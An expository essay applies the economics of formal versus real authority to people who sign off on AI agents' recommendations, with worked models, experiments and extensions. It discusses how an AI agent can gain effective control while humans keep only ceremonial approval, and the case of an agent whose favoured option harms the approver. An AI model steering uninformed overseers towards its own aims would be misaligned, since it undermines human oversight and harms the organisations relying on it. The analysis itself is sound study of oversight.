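# Formal and Real Authority When AI Agents Hold the Relevant Information

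## The right to decide and control over the decision

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to overrule someone else's. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. The economists Aghion and Tirole built a theory on this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), with companies and their managers in mind. It now also applies to people who approve AI systems' recommendations.

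A manufacturer has money for one new plant, and its finance chief asks an AI agent to work out where to build it. The agent chooses the data: four years of regional sales, wage statistics, builders' quotes and a freight forecast. It compares five sites and writes a nine-page investment plan that recommends one of them. The finance chief reads the plan, finds nothing wrong with it and signs. Company rules require her signature before anyone can spend the money, and she was free to withhold it. The example raises the question of who decided where the plant would go.

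The company's records name the finance chief as the decision-maker, and the board will ask her for an explanation if the plant loses money. But suppose the agent had recommended a different site in an equally tidy plan. If she would have signed that plan too, she had no influence on the location. She did have influence if she would have noticed that the freight forecast ignored a port closure and sent the plan back. Her signature doesn't show which of these is true.

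In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-generated shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision after a system has determined what deserves attention and which option comes first. Bader argues that a signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. The article is commentary and includes no measurements, so it doesn't establish how often people in such jobs have actually lost control.

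### The parties

In economics, an agent investigates, recommends or acts on behalf of a principal, who usually holds the formal authority. One person can be both, like the finance chief, who is the software's principal and the shareholders' agent.

Computer scientists use "agent" differently from economists. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines AI agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions in it. This definition concerns what the software can do, whereas the economic one concerns whom the agent works for. The manufacturer's planning system is an agent in both senses, which is why a theory about managers and subordinates can apply to it.

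An approver is the human who must consent to a recommendation before it takes effect. Feng and colleagues use the word more narrowly, in a scale that sorts agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the approver level as one where the user has to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone. The finance chief's role is formally more demanding, since every plan needs her consent.

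Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can build a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action. A company can therefore guarantee the user's formal authority by having the software require approval for every action, but it cannot guarantee real authority this way, because that depends on what the user knows when the request arrives.

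Formal authority can also be divided. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats authority as specific to an action, so someone may have permission to propose but not to approve, or to stop work but not to redirect it. The manufacturer's agent had permission to gather data and make recommendations, but it held no office and nobody could hold it accountable. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues more generally that an organisation's rules can give a machine's outputs authority even though the system does not hold authority as a human office-holder does. It adds that responsibility stays with the people who set up and run the arrangement.

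The same work illustrates how much the rules matter by comparing two organisations. In one, staff can question a system's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, identical recommendations become default work assignments. Employees there can still override the system, but that right is harder to use because they have to justify each departure.

Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without knowing whether another option would be better. The term doesn't imply laziness here, as it does in ordinary speech. The finance chief may have read all nine pages twice and still have rubber-stamped the recommendation, if she didn't know enough about the other four sites to prefer one of them.

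### Hard and soft information

What an approver can know depends partly on whether the information she receives is hard or soft. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the receiver can verify it immediately, without effort or expense. Information is soft if the receiver cannot verify it, so passing it on amounts to only a suggestion.

The investment plan contains both hard and soft information. The construction price for the recommended site is hard information, because the finance chief can check it against the builder's signed quote, which is attached. The plan also relies on a judgement that demand in the region will hold up after a competitor opens nearby, which no document can settle. She can ask the agent for its reasons, but they may rest on further judgements of the same kind.

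An approver who insists on hard information is safer, but she may still be rubber-stamping. Proof that the recommended site will earn a good return doesn't show that it will earn more than the other four. In Aghion and Tirole's basic account, a principal who has learned nothing independently approves the agent's proposal whether or not she can verify what that project will bring her.

The form of the advice can also affect who holds real authority. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Taejin Park (2026) distinguishes predictions, which are inputs to somebody's decision, from recommendations. The large language models that most current AI agents run on typically deliver a proposed action with a rationale. Park calls the result "delegated judgement" and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The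 finance chief, who received five sites and an argument for one of them, had less left to decide than if she had received only a freight forecast.

### Officials, employers and boards

The gap between the right to decide and control over the decision predates software. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber observed that state officials do not own the offices, files and equipment they work with, yet exert substantial control over the administration. He attributed this control to their knowledge. In *Bureaucracy*, he wrote that the political master always stands towards the trained official as "a dilettante facing the expert", whether the master is an electorate, a parliament, an elected president or a hereditary king.

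Weber's example is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who issued furious decrees to abolish serfdom. Officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. Weber thought an absolute monarch is in one respect weaker than a constitutional one, because he depends on the bureaucracy alone for information, while a constitutional king also benefits from public criticism of officials. Officials protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret, and they naturally prefer a poorly informed parliament.

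Weber argued that officials do not hold this power merely because they are indispensable. Slave economies could not function without slaves, who held no power. Similarly, a company may be unable to draw up its investment plans without an AI agent, but that alone does not give the agent control over the investments.

Frederick knew what he wanted and gave the order, but nobody carried it out. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) examines this part of Weber's account, the gap between a right to command and the likelihood of obedience, and proposes a way to measure it in companies that use AI agents, though the method has not yet been tried. The finance chief's agent would obey any instruction to drop the recommended site, but she may not know there is a reason to give one. This kind of failure is harder to see because it involves no disobedience.

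*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) supplied the definition of authority that economists went on to use. A boss has authority over a worker when the worker permits the boss to select what the worker does. Simon contrasted a sales contract, in which the buyer pays for something specified in advance, with an employment contract, in which the worker agrees to let the employer choose the work later, within an "area of acceptance". A bookkeeper will accept a move from invoices to payroll, but probably not a move to unloading lorries. Simon used a model to work out when an employment contract is the rational choice and how wide the employer's authority should then be.

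This definition treats authority as a right to select and leaves out whether the boss knows which selection is good. Aghion and Tirole start from that omission. They note that formal authority may come from owning an asset or from an explicit or implicit contract that assigns the right to decide, but that it need not bring effective control. Shareholders have limited control over the board they elect. The board may in turn be heavily influenced by the top executives, who often rubber-stamp the projects that the divisions send up. Similarly, a country's president really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

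They take the explanation from Weber. A principal with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will hold back if the subordinate is much better informed and the two have aims that are not too far opposed. They use a formal model to work out how much control the subordinate gains this way and what the principal loses.

An AI agent can add a link at the bottom of this chain. The agent writes the plan, the finance chief signs it, and the board approves it. If neither the finance chief nor the board knows enough to choose another site, effective control has passed down two levels to the agent, though nobody's rights have changed.

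This differs from delegation in Aghion and Tirole's sense, in which the principal hands over the right itself and can no longer overrule the agent. Company law and corporate charters do this openly, giving directors wide powers and leaving shareholders formal authority only over specific matters such as mergers, changes to the charter and the election of directors. A shareholder can look up which matters those are. The finance chief gave no such right away, and no document records how much control she still has.

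### Why accepting advice can be the right choice

A gap between the right to decide and actual control is not always a defect. Suppose a plant at the best of the five sites would earn the company $10 million over its life. The agent recommends a site that would earn $7 million, because its instructions gave more weight to an early opening date than the owners would have. A third site would earn $2 million, and the other two would lose $20 million each. The finance chief does not know which site is which.

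If she signs, the company earns $7 million. If she builds nothing, it earns nothing. If she rejects the recommendation and picks one of the other four sites blindly, it loses $7 million on average. So she should sign even if she suspects that another site is better, because she doesn't know which one. Aghion and Tirole describe the poorly informed principal as rubber-stamping "by fear of picking a worse alternative", and in a case like this the fear is justified.

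She could also investigate the sites herself, which would gain the company at most another $3 million. If the investigation would cost more than that, signing is better even if she has plenty of time. The same reasoning applies to much ordinary work. A manager who approved only what she could have worked out alone would get little from employing specialists.

The argument rests on two conditions. The agent must know more than the principal, and its aims must overlap with hers enough that the option it favours is at least a decent one for her. The second condition matters more. If the agent's instructions had led it to favour one of the ruinous sites, the finance chief would have received an equally tidy nine-page plan, and signing it would have cost $20 million. She therefore needs some evidence from outside the plan that their aims overlap, such as the agent's record on earlier investments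 or the instructions it was working under.

There is also a drawback that the figures leave out. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that the checkpoint may become ceremonial unless the person giving approval can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override the recommendation, and that the approver may then have to answer for outcomes she could not meaningfully control. The company can benefit from a plan that its finance chief merely signed, but she still answers to the board when a plan goes wrong.

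An executive who accepts advice from an agent that knows more than she does may keep effective control over the outcome, or she may keep only the formal right to approve it. Her reliance on the agent does little to establish which is true, so we still need to work out when each occurs.

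## How better information gives a subordinate control: the Aghion–Tirole model

In Aghion and Tirole's model, how often an adviser without the right to decide gets his way depends on how likely he is to learn which option suits him and how likely the person in charge is to learn independently which one suits her. Each affects their own chance of learning this by choosing how hard to investigate. That choice depends partly on who holds the right to decide, because researching a proposal is less worthwhile when somebody else may overrule it.

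### Projects, payoffs and the order of events

Suppose the principal is a chief executive and the agent is one of her division managers. They can carry out one of at least three projects, or none, and at first neither can tell the projects apart. Each project would bring the principal a profit or a loss and the agent some private benefit or burden. His benefit might be a perk, a new skill, a chance to show his ability or an easier project to run. If they do nothing, both get zero. Some projects are so bad that picking at random is worse than doing nothing, so a person who has learned nothing about the projects never chooses one unaided.

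The principal's favourite project earns her B, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. The congruence parameters α and β measure how closely their interests align. The principal earns αB on average when the agent's favourite goes ahead, and the agent gets βb on average when the principal's favourite does. Both parameters are above 0 and no higher than 1. The finance chief who signed for a site worth $7 million, when the best was worth $10 million, faced an α of 0.7. If only two projects are worth considering and each person gains from just one of them, α and β both equal the probability that the two people want the same one.

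The principal first decides whether to keep the right to choose the project or give it irrevocably to the agent. She can't write the best project into his contract, because nobody can describe the projects yet. Both then investigate in private. The agent learns the payoffs of every project with probability e, his initiative, and otherwise learns nothing. The principal does the same with probability E, her checking probability. Each chooses his or her own probability. The time and effort required, gP(E) for the principal and gA(e) for the agent, rise more and more steeply as the probability approaches 1. Whoever doesn't have the right to choose then reports as much as he or she likes, and the other picks a project or none.

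The model assumes that an investigation ends in either complete knowledge or complete ignorance, which is rare in practice. It also assumes that the agent receives a fixed wage and cares only about which project goes ahead, whereas most managers also respond to money. In an extension, Aghion and Tirole add a bonus tied to profit, which increases the agent's real authority because he investigates more and the principal has less reason to check. They also consider a principal who waits for the agent's report before investigating, and find essentially the same results.

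### Who gets their way

Suppose the principal keeps the right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project whatever the agent recommends. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, since it is worth αB to her on average and doing nothing is worth zero. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. Their expected payoffs are:

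Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

If the principal is informed, she gets her best profit and the agent gets a share β of his best outcome. If only the agent is informed, he gets his best outcome and she gets a share α of her best profit. Each bears the cost of their own effort to become informed.

The term (1 − E)e measures the agent's real authority. It is the probability that he knows the payoffs and the principal does not, in which case she approves the project he wants. He has no real authority if he never learns the payoffs (e = 0) or if she always does (E = 1).

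Now suppose the principal has given the right away. An informed agent picks his favourite and she can't stop him. If only she is informed, she suggests her favourite and he adopts it, for the same reason that she would have accepted his suggestion. The payoffs become:

Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − gP(E)

Agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − gA(e)

The principal now gets a share α of her best profit whenever the agent is informed, and all of it when only she is. The agent gets his best outcome whenever he is informed, and a share β of it when only the principal is. The principal therefore has real authority without formal authority when only she is informed, which happens with probability (1 − e)E.

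If only one person is informed, that person's preferred project goes ahead no matter who holds the right to decide. The right affects the choice of project only when both are informed, which happens with probability Ee. It has more effect on how hard each of them investigates.

### Why checking can discourage the agent

Each person adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Writing gP′(E) and gA′(e) for the cost of a little more certainty, the conditions when the principal keeps the right are:

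Principal: (1 − αe)B = gP′(E)

Agent: (1 − E)b = gA′(e)

The principal gains B from becoming informed, but gives up the αB that she would have received with probability e by approving the agent's proposal. She therefore checks more when the stakes are higher, when she trusts the agent less and when he is less likely to be informed. The agent gains b from becoming informed only if the principal is uninformed, because otherwise she ignores what he found, so he has less incentive to gather information when she checks more.

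When the agent holds the right, the conditions are:

Principal: (1 − e)B = gP′(E)

Agent: (1 − βE)b = gA′(e)

Under delegation, the agent uses his own knowledge if he has any and the principal's otherwise. Being informed brings him b instead of a probability E of getting βb by adopting her suggestion. As long as β is below 1, he gains more from investigating than he did when she could overrule him. Aghion and Tirole show that delegation therefore raises his effort and lowers hers.

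The model's central trade-off is between the principal's control and the agent's effort. A principal who checks more has more control over which project goes ahead, but her agent brings her fewer projects. If she checks less or hands over the right to decide, he works harder, but she more often ends up with his preferred project instead of hers.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzling funds or cheating on taxes, and more checking makes the agent behave better. In their model, the agent has done nothing wrong, and the principal's investigation discourages the agent's own by making it superfluous.

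Orzach and Quist (2024), in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, argue that even this kind of discouragement depends on how the principal's work and the agent's fit together. In their model, the agent has to come up with an idea, and neither person knows its value until the principal investigates. She may then reject an idea he would have liked, or one that would have hurt them both. If their interests are close enough and the information is valuable enough, he works harder for a principal who checks. Their example is Steve Jobs at Apple, who once requested 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one, and whose designers often described his interventions as motivating. The theoretical point does not depend on this anecdote about an unusual boss. Checking discourages an agent when it gives the principal an alternative to his proposal, but it can encourage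 him when it makes his own proposals more likely to turn out well.

### A worked example

Let B and b both equal 1 and let α and β both equal 0.6. The principal's investigation costs 1.5E²/2 and the agent's costs 1.5e²/2. These quadratic costs are simpler than those in the paper, where Aghion and Tirole assume that marginal cost grows without limit as the probability of becoming informed approaches 1, so that neither party ever reaches certainty. Here marginal cost rises only to 1.5, but since neither party can gain more than 1 from becoming informed, neither probability exceeds two-thirds and certainty is still ruled out.

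If the principal keeps the right to decide, the effort conditions are 1 − 0.6e = 1.5E and 1 − E = 1.5e, which give E = 0.545 and e = 0.303. The agent's real authority is 0.455 × 0.303 = 0.138. The principal expects 0.545 from her own choices and 0.083 from approving the agent's proposals. Subtracting 0.223 for her effort in checking leaves 0.405.

If she delegates, the conditions become 1 − e = 1.5E and 1 − 0.6E = 1.5e. The two effort levels swap because the example is symmetric, and her payoff is 0.396, slightly less than if she keeps the right to decide.

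The next case doubles the principal's cost coefficient from 1.5 to 3 and keeps everything else the same. A heavier workload or a shorter deadline could cause this increase.

| Principal's cost coefficient | Who holds the right to decide | E | e | Chance that the agent's choice goes ahead | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Principal | 0.545 | 0.303 | 0.138 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | Agent | 0.303 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.396 |
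| 3 | Principal | 0.231 | 0.513 | 0.394 | 0.388 |
| 3 | Agent | 0.128 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.394 |

When checking is harder, the principal who keeps the right to decide checks less than half as much as before, and the agent's real authority rises from 0.138 to 0.394. The share of projects going ahead that he effectively chose rises from about 20% to about 63%, even though every project still needs her approval.

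Her payoff under retained authority falls only from 0.405 to 0.388, because the agent responds to her absence by working harder. If his effort had stayed at 0.303, her payoff would have been at most 0.293. Delegation now gives her 0.394, so she does better to delegate. Her payoff is the same under both arrangements when her cost coefficient is 1.8.

The principal can benefit when checking becomes even harder for her. At a coefficient of 10 she is informed only 6% of the time, yet keeping authority gives her a payoff of 0.395, more than at a coefficient of 3. Aghion and Tirole make the general point that a principal who finds checking harder loses control but gains an agent who puts in more effort, so she could end up better or worse off overall.

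The differences between keeping and delegating are small here, under 0.01 in both comparisons, and the figures are not estimates for a real company. Congruence has a much larger effect. If α is 0.2 instead of 0.6, and the cost coefficient is back at 1.5, the principal earns 0.350 by keeping the right to decide and 0.178 by delegating it. Even at a coefficient of 3, she earns 0.230 by keeping it and 0.148 by delegating, so a higher checking cost is not enough reason to let the agent decide when his favourite is worth little to her.

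### Which decisions to delegate

In the model, delegation is more attractive for decisions that matter little to the principal, that matter a great deal to the agent, that she can trust him with, or that are too new for her to have experience with. Some of these conclusions come from delegation's effect on the agent's initiative, and others hold because he values the freedom to decide and will accept a lower wage or give up control elsewhere in return for it.

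Aghion and Tirole isolate the value of freedom by holding both people's efforts fixed and looking at many decisions at once. The principal loses B(1 − α) when the agent's favourite option replaces hers, and the agent loses b(1 − β) in the opposite case. She should give him the decisions on which his loss is largest relative to hers, such as those about his clothes, hairstyle and life outside work. By the same logic, contracts or the law should protect employees from orders they find offensive, such as orders to cover up a scandal or pollute a river.

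The same comparison fits a common pattern in large companies. Headquarters often lets divisions handle manufacturing, purchasing and short-term investment, which affect almost nobody outside the division. It has traditionally kept control of long-term investment, advertising and union negotiations, where α is low because the option a division manager prefers may harm other divisions or later managers.

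A principal with enough experience to know the answer anyway gains little from an agent's initiative in looking for it, so she should keep the decision. Aghion and Tirole apply this to a company's "core competencies", the activities it knows best. Once E is at least as high as α, a principal who had delegated would prefer the agent to learn nothing, because an informed agent brings her αB, while an uninformed one follows her suggestion, which is worth EB to her on average.

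Once the agent's initiative matters, the effect of higher stakes is less clear. A larger B gives the principal more to lose by giving up control, but it also leads her to check more, which discourages the agent further. A higher β clearly weakens the case for giving the agent the right to decide, because he can more readily accept the principal's preferred project and having the right adds less to his effort. The principal can also choose something between keeping the right and giving it up, such as letting the agent go ahead while she keeps the power to stop him at some loss to herself.

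Survey evidence broadly fits these predictions. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015), in *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms*, asked more than 1,000 chief executives and chief financial officers who really made five kinds of financial decision. Chief executives were least likely to delegate mergers and acquisitions, where they probably know more than their subordinates. They delegated investment and the division of capital between units the most, since both require information from subordinates. They also delegated less when they had been in the job longer or had a background in finance, and more when their companies were large or complex. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't establish causes, and executives may not describe their own influence accurately. Graham and colleagues also couldn't measure overload directly, so they used company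 size and complexity as stand-ins.

A field experiment provides stronger evidence that moving the right to decide can change results. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. They shifted authority from the officials who monitored purchases to the officers who made them. This alone reduced the prices paid by 9% without reducing quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year, which suggests that some of the saving came from avoiding slow approvals, not only from the extra initiative that Aghion and Tirole describe.

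### If the agent's favourite does harm

All of these results depend on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that α is positive, meaning that the agent's favourite project leaves the principal better off on average than doing nothing. When information is hard, they assume that it always does. This is a strong assumption. If α were negative and the principal knew it, she would refuse any proposal she could not verify. The agent would then have no real authority and no reason to investigate.

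Aghion and Tirole discuss some exceptions in their footnotes. Suppose one of the projects the agent might propose would lose the principal money, and information is hard. The principal can then withhold approval until the agent proves that his proposal isn't that project. Her formal authority has some force even though she has learned nothing on her own.

Another exception arises when a project known from the start is comfortable for the agent but bad for the principal. An agent with the right to decide might choose it without investigating, so delegation would reduce his initiative. Aghion and Tirole suggest that the principal rule out that project in advance or, if its payoffs become known only later, keep a veto for such cases.

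The basic model also assumes that the principal knows α accurately, and her payoff can fall sharply if she doesn't. In the worked example, if she believes that α is 0.6 when it is really −0.5, her average payoff falls from 0.405 to 0.253 with a cost coefficient of 1.5, and from 0.388 to −0.046 with a coefficient of 3. In the second case, she would have been better off doing nothing. With the lower coefficient, checking partly protects her from her mistake because she seldom has to rely on the agent.

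### A laboratory test

Real authority is hard to measure inside companies. Counting how often principals overrule their agents can understate the principals' control because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, an agent who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and record what each person knew.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned the model into a card game. Their participants, mostly students in Zurich, kept the role of principal or agent throughout and played ten periods with changing partners. Each pair saw 36 cards on a screen, one of which was face up and paid 10 points to each player. Of the 35 face-down cards, a red one was the principal's favourite, a blue one was the agent's, and the other 33 paid nothing.

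The principal first either kept the right to pick a card or gave that right to the agent. Each player then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of seeing all the cards. The cost of effort was quadratic, rising from 0 points at zero effort to 25 points at 100. The player without the right could then recommend a card, and the other player chose one.

Each player's favourite project paid that player 40 points and the other player either 35 or 20. Fehr and colleagues ran a separate version of the game for each combination of these payoffs. Measured from the 10 points that players could get without searching, payoffs of 35 and 20 correspond to congruence of 0.83 and 0.33. The effort figures below apply when the principal kept the right to decide.

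| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Choice that should pay the principal more | How often principals delegated | Principal's effort, predicted and actual | Agent's effort, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 55, 55.7 | 25, 22.8 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 55, 66.1 | 25, 14.3 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 45, 48.2 | 35, 26.5 |
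| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 45, 58.2 | 35, 17.3 |

The results closely matched the model's prediction that uninformed principals would rubber-stamp informed agents' recommendations. Principals who kept the right to decide and saw the cards chose their own favourite every time. Those who kept it but did not see the cards followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases, and informed agents recommended their own favourite in 92.5%.

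The predictions about delegation were less accurate. Principals kept authority 64.5% of the time with symmetric payoffs and 57.3% of the time with asymmetric ones, in cases where delegating should have earned them more. If everyone had behaved as the theory predicts, delegating would have earned principals only 0.7 points more per period in the symmetric version. In practice, principals who delegated in that version earned 24.9 points on average, against 19.1 for those who didn't. In the asymmetric version, the averages were 26.6 and 18.4.

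Pessimism about the agents doesn't explain why principals were reluctant to delegate. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much effort they expected from the agents, then calculated what those who kept the right to decide would have earned by delegating. Based on the principals' own expectations, keeping the right was a mistake in 68% of cases in the symmetric version and 92% in the asymmetric one. Inexperience explains only part of the reluctance. In a version with 50 periods and a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

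A dislike of being overruled seems to have made principals less willing to delegate. Principals who delegated, found out which card they wanted and then saw the agent pick another were less likely to delegate in the next period than those who had received the same payoff without seeing the cards. In another version, principals who delegated could no longer search or make recommendations, so agents could not overrule them. Principals in this version delegated 67.1% of the time, compared with 41.3% in a similar version where agents could overrule them, even though delegation brought a smaller gain. Fehr and colleagues attribute this to regret, since a principal who sees the cards after delegating knows that she could have had her favourite.

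Players in control also generally searched too hard. In 66% of cases, principals who kept the right to decide searched harder than was most profitable given how hard they expected the agent to search. Agents who received the right made the corresponding mistake in 77% of cases. Agents without the right searched less than predicted in every version. Much of that shortfall was sensible, because they expected the principals to search hard, and their average effort was close to the best response to that expectation.

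Some subordinates did give up, however. Agents in that role chose no effort in 28.5% to 50.3% of their decisions, depending on the version. This was almost never the best choice, because the first five percentage points of certainty cost only 0.06 points. To see whether agents were punishing principals for keeping control, Fehr and colleagues had a computer assign control at random in one version. The agents' effort was no different, so resentment of the principal is an unlikely explanation.

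A later experiment casts doubt on how general the discouragement is. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, had 202 students in Fribourg play the two versions in which principals should delegate. When principals kept the right to decide, agents chose an average effort of 36.9 in the symmetric version and 34.3 in the asymmetric one. Predicted effort was 35 in both, and the Zurich agents had averaged only about 26 and 17. The Fribourg agents even searched harder than was most profitable given what they expected of the principals.

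Herz and Zihlmann also asked the agents who ought to have the right to decide. In the symmetric version, 85% were indifferent. In the asymmetric version, where the principal's favourite cost the agent far more than the agent's favourite cost the principal, 66% thought they should have the right themselves. Effort was about 7% lower in the asymmetric version, although the agents' financial incentives when the principal kept control were the same in both. The difference was only marginally significant, but it was larger among agents whose view of the principal's right had changed more. A human subordinate's initiative may therefore depend on a factor the model omits, whether he accepts the principal's right to overrule him.

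## What changes when the informed party is an AI

A human agent in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates less when the principal checks more. An AI agent can compare another fifty sites with some extra computing time, so it has little reason to investigate less when the principal checks more. This difference affects how much control the principal has and whether she should ever give up the right to decide.

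### An agent that needs no encouragement

In the worked example, the agent's investigation cost 1.5e²/2. If the coefficient fell from 1.5 to 0.1, he would investigate enough to be certain of learning the payoffs unless the principal checked more than 90% of the time. So e is close to 1 for an AI agent that investigates at almost no cost, however closely the principal checks.

The results below are derived from the model for a case that Aghion and Tirole did not consider. For the busy principal from the example, with B = 1, α = 0.6 and a cost coefficient of 3, setting e to 1 changes the effort condition to 1 − 0.6 = 3E, so E = 0.133. She expects 0.133 from her own choices and 0.520 from approving the AI's proposals. Subtracting 0.027 for her effort leaves 0.627.

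| Agent | Who holds the right to decide | E | e | Chance that the agent's choice goes ahead | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Principal | 0.231 | 0.513 | 0.394 | 0.388 |
| Human | Agent | 0.128 | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0.394 |
| AI | Principal | 0.133 | 1 | 0.867 | 0.627 |
| AI | Agent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 |

The principal's payoff is about 60% higher with the AI than with the human agent, but she has less control, because the AI has more than twice the human's real authority. With the human agent, neither party learned anything 37% of the time and no project went ahead, whereas the AI always has a proposal. She also checks less, because approving the AI's proposal already brings her 0.6 and finding her own favourite would add only 0.4. Checking less is her best choice here, not a sign of laziness or too much trust.

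Her motive for giving up formal authority also disappears. The human agent worked harder when she couldn't overrule him, but the AI is informed either way, so delegation only removes her chance to substitute her own favourite. Even if e is below 1, as long as it is the same under both arrangements, the right to decide is worth an extra Ee(1 − α)B to her at any given level of checking. Aghion and Tirole's other reason for delegating, that people will accept lower pay for the freedom to decide, has no obvious counterpart for software.

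The right adds little, however. Her approval step raises her payoff by at most 0.027, from 0.600 to 0.627. If a payoff of 1 stands for $10 million, that is about $270,000, and a company that lost more than this by waiting for her signature would do better to let the AI act alone. The gain also shrinks as checking gets harder, and at a cost coefficient of 10 her payoff is only 0.608. The human agent made up for this by working harder, but an AI that is already fully informed can't.

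The working paper *AI as Strategist* reaches a related conclusion using a different model, in which a strategist can work through control or influence. In this model, an AI needs less formal authority in the data-rich areas where its analysis is better than a human's.

### When the AI works alongside an employee

Many companies add an AI and keep the employee. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to this case. The AI investigates in place of the principal. With probability q, its reliability, it learns the payoffs of all the projects and identifies the one best for the principal. The employee still investigates at a cost to himself, and his favourite project is still worth αB to the principal. She gives the final decision to either the employee or the AI, and the other reports its findings.

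If the AI decides, the principal's expected payoff is qB + (1 − q)eαB. The employee chooses his effort e so that (1 − q)b = g′(e), which is the subordinate's usual condition with q in place of E. His findings matter only when the AI finds nothing, so he puts in less effort as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

If the employee decides, she expects eαB + (1 − e)qB, and his effort satisfies (1 − βq)b = g′(e). He works harder than before, but he can still fall back on the AI, and he relies on it more if its suggestion suits him almost as well as his own favourite. A human approver with the final say over an AI's recommendation is in the same position. She gains less by investigating when the AI is more reliable and its aims are closer to hers.

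The AI should always hold the decision right if q is at least as high as α, because even an employee who was certain to be informed would then bring the principal no more than the AI does by itself. If q is lower, the answer depends on how much harder the employee works when the decision is his. Suppose α = 0.9, β = 0.6, q = 0.5, B = b = 1, and effort costs e²/2. The employee learns the payoffs 70% of the time if he decides and 50% of the time if the AI does. The principal's expected payoff is 0.78 if the employee decides and 0.725 if the AI does, so she should let the employee decide.

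Athey and colleagues also ask whether the principal is better off having the AI. With the same effort cost and an AI that decides, the employee's effort is 1 − q and the principal's payoff is q + α(1 − q)². Without an AI, her payoff is α. The table shows the results for α = 0.9.

| AI's reliability (q) | Employee's chance of learning the payoffs | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.900 |
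| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.756 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.806 |
| 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

The principal does worse with the AI than without it unless q exceeds 2 − 1/α, which is about 0.89. An AI that finds her best project four times out of five would leave her with 0.836, because the employee would almost stop looking.

This threshold is high because the special case assumes an unusually good employee, who always learns the payoffs when he works alone. If his effort cost were 50% higher, he would succeed alone only two-thirds of the time, and the threshold would fall to 0.33 by the same calculation. The warning therefore applies mainly to companies whose employees are already diligent and have aims similar to the company's.

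Athey and colleagues identify four types of AI. A "replacement AI" holds the decision right, and the principal wants it to be as reliable as possible. An "augmentation AI" advises an employee who decides, and the principal still benefits from making it more reliable because this hardly changes the employee's effort. An "unreliable AI" makes the decisions, but the principal keeps it less reliable than is technically possible so that the employee stays alert. An "antagonistic AI" advises an employee who decides, and the principal biases it towards options the employee would dislike so that the employee works harder to avoid depending on it. The last two types follow from the mathematics, and Athey and colleagues give no example of a company that has tried either.

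### Who should decide last

In these models, a decision-maker who overrules somebody else is always right about what she wants, but real reviewers sometimes replace a good proposal with a bad one. *Optimal Integration* (Zhong, 2025) studies a chain of decision-makers who can each correct earlier errors but may also introduce new ones. Zhong measures decision-makers' quality by how well they correct errors relative to how many they add, and shows that those with the highest quality should come last.

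An example with two reviewers illustrates the rule. Suppose 20% of proposals are wrong. A human reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the sound ones, while an AI reviewer corrects 50% and spoils 2%. The human catches more errors, but the AI has the better ratio of correction rate to spoiling rate, at 25 to 1 against 12 to 1. If the human reviews first and the AI decides last, 7.8% of the decisions are wrong, compared with 9.1% in the opposite order.

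Zhong concludes that generative AI is more likely to belong at the end of a decision chain, where it saves human effort at the risk of hallucinations, or false statements presented as true. In Zhong's model, people who decide late should also work harder than those who decide early and focus on avoiding new errors. A good final approver might therefore rarely overrule earlier decisions, which would make her hard to distinguish from one who approves everything without checking.

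The earlier result that a principal should keep the right to decide needs qualifying, because keeping it could leave her worse off if she sometimes overrules the AI by mistake. But Zhong's criterion concerns accuracy, and an AI could be very accurate about an objective that differs slightly from the principal's.

A human with the final say may also find that reviewing isn't worth the effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or accept the AI's result unchecked. She weighs success against her own effort, while her employer cares more about success and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

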